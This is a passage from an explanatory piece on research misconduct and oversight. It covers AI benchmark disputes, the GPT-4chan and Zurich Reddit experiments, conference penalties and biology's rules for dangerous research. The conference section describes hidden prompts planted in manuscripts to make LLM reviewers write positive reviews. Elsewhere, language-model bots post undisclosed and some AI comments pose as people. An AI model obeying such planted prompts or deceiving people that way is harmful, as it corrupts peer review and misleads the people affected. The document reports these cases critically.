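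Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. It also said the study understated the share of open models, which Arena put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about categories, since the study counts fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and its figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

Unequal access isn't misconduct under the federal definition, and whether it is even a questionable practice is disputed, since a website can have good reasons to show popular models more often. Private test sets pose a similar problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of their testing process. Hiding the questions helps prevent contamination, but readers must then trust the evaluator and anyone with early access.

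Trust became an issue with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's financial support in a revised version of its paper. In January 2025 a contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding.

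Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, admitted that the organisation should have been more open. He said its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI later disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

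None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%, but the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch AI had also changed the set of problems. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

Hiding the funding was still a questionable practice, because it kept readers from judging the result properly and mathematicians from deciding whether they wanted to work for an AI developer. But it isn't fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, because the definition covers how researchers produce and report results, not who paid for them. The people involved disagreed about whether OpenAI's access mattered, given its promise. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a verbal promise, so the set with hidden solutions was the more useful remedy.

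### Experiments on people who have not consented

A study can produce accurate data and report it truthfully but still wrong its participants by deceiving them. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test whether the comments could change people's minds, and the creator of GPT-4chan let his model post on an internet forum whose users didn't know they were talking to a machine.

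The eCFR text of the federal misconduct rule leaves the treatment of human subjects to other regulations. Experimenting on people without consent is therefore not research misconduct under the rule, although it can be a serious breach of research ethics. Universities usually require an ethics board to review research on people. Companies that fund their own research often have no equivalent duty, and they routinely show different versions of a product to different users to see which works better. People disagree about when such a trial becomes an experiment that needs specific consent.

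Visitors to Chatbot Arena know they are comparing anonymous models, so they have agreed to more than the Reddit users had. But they may not realise that some companies are using their votes to choose between dozens of private variants. The critics' own experiment raises a smaller version of this problem, since volunteers compared models without knowing that two entries were identical. Singh and colleagues entered only two copies to take up less of the volunteers' time.

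### Marketing, honest error and reporting standards

One objection to this discussion of misconduct is that companies are just marketing their products. A company that highlights its best benchmark results is much like a car maker that advertises its fastest lap, and customers know to allow for this. The comparison is reasonable when customers can try the model and run the same tests, but weaker when the company withholds information they would need, such as how many variants it tested or that it paid for the benchmark.

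The marketing defence also fails for safety tests, because their results inform the decision to release a model. A developer that presents a safety report as scientific evidence can't reasonably defend its omissions as advertising. In these tests, developers often have an incentive to report low scores, since a low score on a dangerous ability may let them avoid stricter safeguards. If noise of 10 points affected each run, reporting the lowest of 27 runs would understate the danger by about 20 points on average.

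Honest error is a better explanation for some cases, especially contamination. One test is whether the errors favour the developer. Accidental mistakes unconnected to a developer's interests should lower its scores about as often as they raise them, while choosing the best variant almost always raises them. Contamination complicates this test because it tends to raise scores even when it is accidental. A pattern of favourable errors is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove intent by itself. Researchers have now publicised the bias from picking the best variant, so a developer that continues to do so without disclosing it will find it harder to claim that it didn't know the risk.

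Better reporting would resolve many of these disputes without anyone having to prove intent. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers correct for selection. A limit alone would only reduce the bias, since the best score among three equally good variants is still about 0.85 standard deviations too high on average.

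Arena adopted a weaker remedy. In its reply to the study, it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Its policy of 30 April 2026 applies a "preliminary" label to any score that includes votes from before release. This covers more models than the original promise but requires only "enough" fresh votes rather than a set number. Arena still shares the results of unreleased variants only with the company that made them.

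In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it explain how they built and scored a test, which version of the model they used, how they tried to draw out its abilities, and how certain the results are. To address the problems described here, a report would also need to give the number of variants and runs, any known overlap with the training data, and who funded the test or saw the questions in advance.

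Standards like these could eventually establish the accepted practices that a misconduct finding requires. If most developers reported how many variants they had tested, a developer that hid 26 of 27 results would depart from a known practice, and the omission would be much harder to excuse as marketing or error.

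## How misconduct is investigated and punished

A developer that hid 26 of 27 results would face consequences only if someone had the authority to investigate. US universities that take federal research money must have a procedure for investigating misconduct. A company that pays for its own research does not have to have such a procedure, and a person working alone has no institution to run one.

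### The procedure at a university

Both federal misconduct rules depend on who funds the research. The HHS rule can therefore cover industrial laboratories and even independent researchers if they seek or receive HHS research funding. The National Science Foundation's rule, *Research Misconduct* (2021), requires the disputed work itself to be connected with NSF, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2023), which oversees these cases. A professor's company-funded paper can fall outside that rule even if NSF pays for other work in the same department, though the university can still apply its own policy.

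The two agencies' procedures are similar. They differ sharply from what happens elsewhere:

1. **Allegation.** Anyone can report a researcher to the university's research integrity officer or to the agency. In a company, a complaint goes to a manager or an internal hotline, if there is one. If the researcher works alone, the complainant can write to the website that hosts the work, or complain in public.
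2. **Assessment.** The officer checks whether the allegation fits the definition of misconduct, concerns funded research, and is specific enough to look into. An officer who drops the case has to record why. A company has no such duty, and a hosting site checks only whether the work breaks its terms of use.
3. **Inquiry.** The university secures the research records, if possible before the accused learns of the allegation or at the same time. It then has 90 days to decide whether the case deserves an investigation, but it can't make a finding of misconduct yet. A company could secure its own records easily, but outsiders can rarely make it do so. Without a court order, nobody can secure the records of someone who works alone.
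4. **Investigation.** The university has 180 days to interview the accused, the complainant and other witnesses, and to write a report. The accused sees the evidence and gets 30 days to comment on a draft. A company can choose its own investigators and limit what they examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. With a lone researcher, critics and journalists have to work from whatever is public.
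5. **Decision.** A senior official other than the research integrity officer decides the case, and the agency can review the result. In a company, the executives who decide may have approved the conduct themselves. Nobody has this role for a lone researcher.
6. **Sanction.** The university can discipline the researcher. The agency can demand a correction, suspend or end a grant, or start proceedings to bar the researcher from all federal funding for a time. A company can dismiss an employee. A lone researcher can lose accounts and reputation.
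7. **Appeal.** A researcher has 30 days to contest an agency's finding, before an administrative law judge at HHS or the director at NSF. A company's employee may have to rely on employment law, and a lone researcher can only ask the website to reconsider.

The procedure is slow. Even if the university meets both deadlines, the inquiry and investigation can take nine months, plus up to 30 days between them. By then a company may have replaced the model under investigation. But the time allows for protections that informal methods lack. At NSF, for example, the inspector general investigates, the deputy director decides and the director hears appeals, so nobody judges their own work. In plagiarism cases the inspector general's office usually writes first to the accused alone, to keep an unfounded accusation from spreading.

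Universities have a reason to protect their staff, especially those who bring in large grants. HHS bars anyone with an unresolved conflict of interest from running a case, and can take over cases from a university that handles them badly. When choosing a penalty, HHS considers whether the misconduct was part of a pattern, whether the researcher admitted it, and whether they retaliated against anyone, according to the eCFR.

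The rule on missing records would make the biggest difference to foundation-model research. If an accused researcher claims to have the relevant records but refuses to produce them, the refusal counts as evidence of misconduct. When a company keeps its training data or unpublished test scores secret, the secrecy doesn't count as evidence against it.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known case involving someone outside any institution began on 3 June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about GPT-4chan, a language model he had built to imitate the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The board is full of racist and misogynistic posts. Kilcher had fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on a public dataset of more than three million of the board's threads. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*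 (Mellor, 2022) gives the size of the dataset as 134.5 million posts.

He then let bots use the model to post on the board without disclosing that they were bots. They made over 30,000 posts, about 10% of all posts on the board during the two days they were active. Some users suspected a government agent or a team of people. The bots were exposed by their empty posts, which they made because the model had learned from users who posted pictures without text, but the bots could not post pictures.

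Kilcher also published the model's weights on Hugging Face, but kept the bots' code private. In the model card, he warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. After complaints, Hugging Face restricted access with a vetting feature that its engineers had rushed to finish, then disabled access altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient (2022).

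The company accepted some of the blame. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, when the vetting feature wasn't ready, and that it should probably have asked him to wait. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it if Kilcher had asked.

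On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the deployment. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including employees of DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. But they wrote that Kilcher's conduct "does not meet any test of reasonableness" and deserved censure (quoted in AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*).

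### Condemning someone without a settled norm

The signatories also wrote that the AI community lacked norms for responsible development and deployment. They could still consistently call Kilcher's conduct clearly irresponsible, because a field can agree on an extreme case before it agrees on where irresponsible conduct begins. Kilcher had also broken older rules that don't depend on any norm about AI. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, argues that both the deception and the release of the model violated standard guidelines for research ethics. University ethics boards enforce such guidelines, but Kilcher was working outside any institution, so no board reviewed his plan.

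Despite the lack of norms, the signatories could reasonably criticise Kilcher on general ethical grounds. If they had wanted to impose a formal penalty, such as a ban from conferences, it would have been harder to justify because he could not have known the rule in advance.

Kilcher described the project as "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that users of the board expect bots and foul language, that nobody had named a concrete harm, and that people could do the same things with earlier models. The last point, about marginal risk, has some force because the original model and the dataset were already public. Andrey Kurenkov replied in The Gradient that a ready-made model still saves work for anyone who wants to build a hate-speech bot, and that a lack of documented harm after a few days proves little. He later signed the statement.

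None of these arguments answers the objection about consent. Kilcher neither told the board's users about the experiment nor asked them to agree to it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, pointed out that many of those users were under age or belonged to the groups that the posts attacked.

Kilcher also claimed as a scientific result that GPT-4chan scored better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Vee considers this a legitimate contribution because it exposed a weakness in the test. Kurenkov notes that on the multiple-choice version all of these models did worse than random guessing, so training that merely made the answers more random would have raised the score. Kilcher could have made the point about the test without posting anything on 4chan.

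A more general objection is that a letter signed by hundreds of people against one person is not a fair procedure. Kilcher received no formal charge, had no hearing before people signed, and had nobody to appeal to. The signatories didn't have to examine evidence or declare their interests. One of them, Antonis Papasavva, was the lead author of the dataset Kilcher had used. This need not have biased him, but Vee asks whether the people who supplied the data and tools share responsibility for the model. A university would have had to consider that question before letting any of them judge the case.

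The unfairness was limited here because Kilcher had described the experiment in his own video, so the main facts were not in dispute. The signatories also imposed no penalty beyond criticism, and he could reply to a large audience. A mass letter would be much less suitable for a contested charge, such as inventing data, because most signatories could not check it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

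Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a similar experiment, even though the university had an ethics committee. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The models sometimes posed as people such as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, so that the argument could appeal to them. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

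The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. According to the university, the ethics committee had warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. But the committee could only make recommendations, and the researchers went ahead without telling users or obeying the forum's rule. They argued that the study would not have worked if people had known about it.

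The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. When the moderators asked it to block publication, it first replied that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers decided not to publish after a public outcry. The university also said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

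A draft of the study reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but the paper never went through peer review. Withholding it denies the researchers a reward for deceiving people. It also prevents other scientists from properly examining the study for which the users were deceived.

Unlike Kilcher's critics, the university had the study's file, knew what its committee had advised, and could discipline a researcher without publishing a name. But it had no committee with the power to stop the experiment.

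### Penalties imposed by conferences

Researchers in both companies and universities want to publish at the main machine learning conferences, which gives the organisers some power over them. In the largest recent penalty, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers in March 2026, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers had used large language models (LLMs) after agreeing not to (ICML, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

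The penalty depended on reciprocal reviewing, in which submitters must nominate a qualified person for each paper to review other people's work. Reviewers said in advance whether they preferred a policy that banned LLMs or one that allowed limited help from them, and the organisers told each reviewer which policy to follow. To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out. These instructions would subtly change any review that an LLM wrote. One version of the announcement links the rejected papers to 398 reviewers, and another links them to 506.

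ICML explicitly made no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. A university could not make a federal finding of misconduct on that basis, because it has to prove at least recklessness. The organisers could act without such proof because the reviewers had accepted a specific written rule. Enforcing such a rule is much simpler than arguing about accepted practices, but it can harm innocent co-authors. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the organisers may reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects their duties, regardless of the paper's merit.

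Authors have also tried to manipulate reviewers who use LLMs. In July 2025 people found hidden instructions in 18 manuscripts posted online, such as to give only a positive review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports that one author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the instructions as a test of whether reviewers were obeying the rules.

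The organisers of ICML 2025, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), called it scientific misconduct to hide an instruction in a paper to get a favourable review. They rejected the excuse that reviewers weren't supposed to use LLMs anyway, comparing the practice to bribing a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. Such instructions don't fit easily under fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so the conference was using a broader definition of misconduct than the federal one. The organisers allowed hidden instructions that only detect whether a reviewer has used an LLM.

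That distinction can be hard for a reviewer to see. NeurIPS, another leading conference, later hid instructions in the papers it sent out for review. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing. An honest reviewer who notices one could easily blame the authors. The organisers told reviewers who asked not to penalise individual papers, but that doesn't help an author whose reviewer never asks. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defended the method as "viable and feasible".

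The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejects papers that rely extensively on LLMs without disclosing it. Its policy also forbids false claims and fabricated data, whether or not an author used an LLM, which brings the policy closer to the federal definition of research misconduct.

At ICML, the programme chairs, an integrity chair or an oversight committee investigate suspected breaches, and chairs with a conflict of interest step aside. The investigators can examine papers and reviews but have no authority to search a company's servers. A developer can also avoid conferences by announcing its results on its own website.

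### What each body can do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, has a code of ethics and can act against members who violate it. Its powers add to those of universities, conferences, hosting platforms and employers, but none of these bodies has both authority over everyone and access to all the evidence.

| Body | Whom it can reach | Strongest penalty | Main weakness |
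|---|---|---|---|
| University | Its staff and students | Dismissal or expulsion | It investigates its own people |
| Conference | Authors and reviewers | Rejection of all their papers | It can't demand a company's records |
| ACM | Its members, and authors in its publications | Expulsion, or a ban on publishing with it | ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR are not ACM conferences |
| Hosting platform | Anyone who uploads a model | Removal of the model or account | Existing copies keep working |
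| Employer | Its staff | Dismissal | It may have ordered the conduct or profited from it |

Hosting platforms can act fastest, but they can judge only what they see on their sites. Hugging Face restricted GPT-4chan within days, when a university might still have been deciding whether to investigate. Employers have the best evidence and often the strongest reason not to use it. For example, if Meta's staff hid the use of different models for different Llama 4 benchmarks, the proof would be in Meta's own records, which an outside investigator could examine only with the company's cooperation or through a court or government agency.

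### Protection for people who report misconduct

Outsiders therefore often depend on employees to tell them what a company has done. People who speak up can face abuse even when they have no reason to fear retaliation from an employer. After Oakden-Rayner criticised Kilcher, she received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

In federally funded research, HHS requires institutions to take reasonable steps to protect complainants, witnesses and committee members from retaliation. The protection covers complaints made in good faith, meaning those the person reasonably believes, even if they turn out to be wrong. NSF keeps informants' names confidential as far as the law allows. Neither rule protects someone who reports misconduct in research that a company funds itself.

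Company employees have had to rely mainly on general whistleblower laws, which often protect people only when they report something illegal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that these laws were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A month earlier, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms.

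California filled part of the gap when its law on frontier AI safety took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of this law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. Developers can't use contracts to prevent such reports, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

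These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they don't cover disclosures to journalists. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety tester who reported a falsified test for biological weapons would probably be protected. A colleague who revealed that the company had published only the best of 27 leaderboard scores would probably have to rely on other laws, such as those against misleading investors or customers. The attorney general can also decline to investigate a protected report, whereas a university must investigate a credible allegation about federally funded research.

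## How biology built its rules for dangerous research

Universities investigate misconduct largely because they could otherwise lose federal money, and biologists follow many of their safety rules for the same reason. The rules began in 1974 as a request from a few scientists to their colleagues. Within two years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, was requiring its grantees to follow a version of them.

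### The 1974 moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off the experiment.

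In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and Berg formed a committee the next year. Its members wanted an international conference, but the technique had become so simple that somebody might do the riskiest experiments before it met. So in July 1974 they published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, the letter covered two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, also signed.

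The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and claims that everyone observed it, although many scientists protested. Nobody was checking, so the claim is hard to verify, but it is plausible because the pause lasted only about seven months, left most research alone, and was due to be reconsidered at a conference. The moratorium had a stated rule that scientists seem to have generally followed, but no sanction beyond the disapproval of colleagues. The letter also asked NIH to write guidelines, so its signatories did not expect goodwill to be enough for long.

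### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to the conference's statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants were particularly concerned with whether to end the pause. They decided that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

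The rules relied on two kinds of containment. Physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria too weak to survive outside it. Scientists could combine the two, and more dangerous experiments needed more of both.

This approach let people who disagreed about the danger agree on a procedure. If an estimate of risk turned out wrong, NIH could move an experiment to a different level without rewriting the whole system. It did so often after publishing its Guidelines in June 1976, and by the early 1980s it had relaxed the rules for most recombinant DNA work because the feared accidents had not happened.

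The 1976 Guidelines had four levels of physical containment. Laboratories now use four biosafety levels (BSL), which apply to natural pathogens as well.

| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Laboratory strains of *E. coli* that don't make healthy adults ill | Open benches, protective clothing, handwashing |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and cabinets for work that could create a spray |
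| BSL-3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Air that flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors, all open work in cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone |

The levels also determine which accidents a laboratory must report immediately. Institutions must immediately report a definite exposure to recombinant material at BSL-2, and even a possible one at BSL-3 or BSL-4, according to NIH's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH, 2026). They have 30 days to report other significant accidents.

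### How funding made the rules bind

The Guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, not a law. If a laboratory breaks them, NIH can stop funding that project or all recombinant DNA research at the institution. A careless scientist can therefore cost colleagues their grants, which gives the administration a reason to supervise work it might otherwise leave alone.

Most of the supervision is local. Each institution must register a biosafety committee with NIH, and at least two members must come from outside the institution. The committee reviews proposed experiments and checks that the containment is adequate.

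In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients abroad without his university's approval. He had to resign as head of his department, and NIH showed that it would use its power by taking away some of his funding.

The arrangement was weak because it bound only institutions that wanted NIH funding. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and other firms soon followed it into genetic engineering without needing NIH grants. Congress debated bills that would have covered them but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance that made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Elsewhere, many companies followed the Guidelines voluntarily.

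### The H5N1 papers

The Guidelines deal mainly with accidents. After someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians in 2001, officials also began to worry about dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that people could easily misuse to cause serious harm. In 2004 a National Academies committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special review, and the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only give advice.

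Biology's hardest case involved H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but did not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air without their help. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 protein on the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September and sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

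The dispute over the papers then went through several stages:

1. In December 2011 the advisory board asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let a reader recreate the viruses.
2. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. They extended it for about a year, until January 2013, as Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports.
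3. In February experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought that the details would help countries watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and that nobody had a practical way to share them only with people who needed them.
4. In March the board considered revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it.
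5. *Nature* published in May. *Science* followed in June, after the Dutch government had granted Fouchier an export licence for his manuscript.

The board reviewed the research when it could do least to control it. The viruses were already in two laboratories' freezers, so the board's decision couldn't affect the chance of an accidental release. An audience in Malta had heard the main result, and colleagues and reviewers had read drafts. Withholding the details would also have kept them from the health officials the work was meant to help.

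An earlier review could have stopped the experiments or required safer versions of them. But reviewers who read a proposal have to guess what the experiment will produce, so a funder also needs to be able to stop a project partway through if the results turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Later American policies moved toward both earlier review and the power to stop projects already under way.

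### American rules since 2012

The US government published its first policy on dual-use research the same week the board changed its mind. The government has since replaced or suspended its rules several times.

| Date | Measure | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Dual-use policies | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies, and later institutions, had to review projects |
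| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | No new federal money |
| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Work expected to enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Review by the health department before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | More pathogens, and any that an experiment could turn into a pandemic threat | Local review, then federal review of the riskiest work |
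| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Funding suspended, and the 2024 policy to be replaced |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Seven kinds of outcome with any biological agent | No federal funding |

The early policies affected few projects. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 listed agents and found a handful that needed special attention. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* notes that scientists themselves had to alert their institutions to work that might qualify.

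The 2014 funding pause followed accidents at government laboratories, including one in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax. The pause covered gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. The government lifted it in December 2017, six years after the H5N1 experiments, when the health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund such work. According to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Klotz and Koblentz called the principles behind these rules reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

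Under the existing criteria, reviewers had concentrated on pathogens that kill a large share of the people they infect. But Covid-19 caused enormous harm because it was so contagious. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), the advisory board's draft proposals would therefore have extended reviews to pathogens with a low fatality rate.

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the resulting policy covered more experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal. The policy avoided the term "gain of function", which many people considered too vague. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus for being clearer than the old rules, but regretted how little the government would tell the public about the research. COGR, an association of research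 universities, expected that local committees would have to review substantially more projects.

Universities had a year to prepare for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order brought back the vague term "gain-of-function". The replacement policy came more than ten months after the deadline.

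### What is in force in late 2026

The United States Government's new policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, letting it infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct agent. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he concludes that it rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

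Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposal falls, or might fall, under the ban. If it might, a review group at their institution weighs the risks and benefits. A single national review body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the agency should fund it. The researchers must also have a plan to prevent the banned outcomes. If such an outcome seems possible during the project, they must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

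A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. Funding agreements will also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly lied to get paid. To catch false declarations, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants said the ban did not cover.

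Much of this system did not yet exist in mid-November. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. In *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, Harvard Medical School still told researchers to watch for the guidance. The July policy has formally replaced the dual-use policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. But the suspension of May 2025 remains in force, and projects that NIH has flagged stay paused, until agencies issue their guidance and the new reviews can begin.

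Two older sets of rules also still apply. The NIH Guidelines cover recombinant DNA, and the Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The program is based on legislation, so it covers private laboratories too.

### Gaps in the American rules

The most persistent gap in the rules has been privately funded research. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with the original strain of the Covid virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that the university maintained the experiments had no federal funding, so they fell outside the federal rules.

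Under the July policy, a university that receives federal life-science money must screen all its research and report privately funded cases to its main federal funder each year. That would bring a case like Boston's to the government's attention, but the ban applies only to federally funded research. The policy merely encourages companies without federal money to adopt similar checks, with a warning that refusal may count against them if they seek it later. The government admits in a footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all such research.

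It can reach some companies through their customers. NIH guidance from November 2026 gives NIH-funded researchers until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. A supplier that ignores the policy will lose those customers, even if it has never applied for a grant.

Both lists and broad definitions have caused trouble. Researchers can check a list of pathogens to see in advance whether a rule applies to them, but the list leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. The 2014 list of 15 agents contained no coronavirus. The July policy covers any biological agent, so it relies on phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences" and "non-trivial likelihood", which two reasonable committees could easily read differently. It also describes the banned research as unacceptable in any circumstances, but includes a footnote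 requesting that reviewers weigh the possible medical benefits.

Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, told reporters that the way agencies apply the policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will hinder work on future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

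The suspension already gives that worry some support. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were still on hold and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Some tuberculosis research may well be dangerous, for example if it makes the bacterium resistant to drugs. But if a rule meant to prevent pandemics mostly stops work on a disease like this, its definition probably covers the wrong projects.

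Local review has also been uneven. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory, and the university did not report the infection, although the law required it to. A campaign group uncovered the case a year later by requesting records, and alerted the government. The CDC then suspended the university's research on listed pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

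NIH has made such checks easier since June 2025 by publishing the membership of every biosafety committee and expecting institutions to post the committees' minutes online. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the Guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms. It would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. It includes required templates for minutes and accident reports, which would make committees easier to compare. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft.

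### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

A scientist can also avoid oversight by raising private money and lying to the people meant to check the work. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls' father had HIV, and He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

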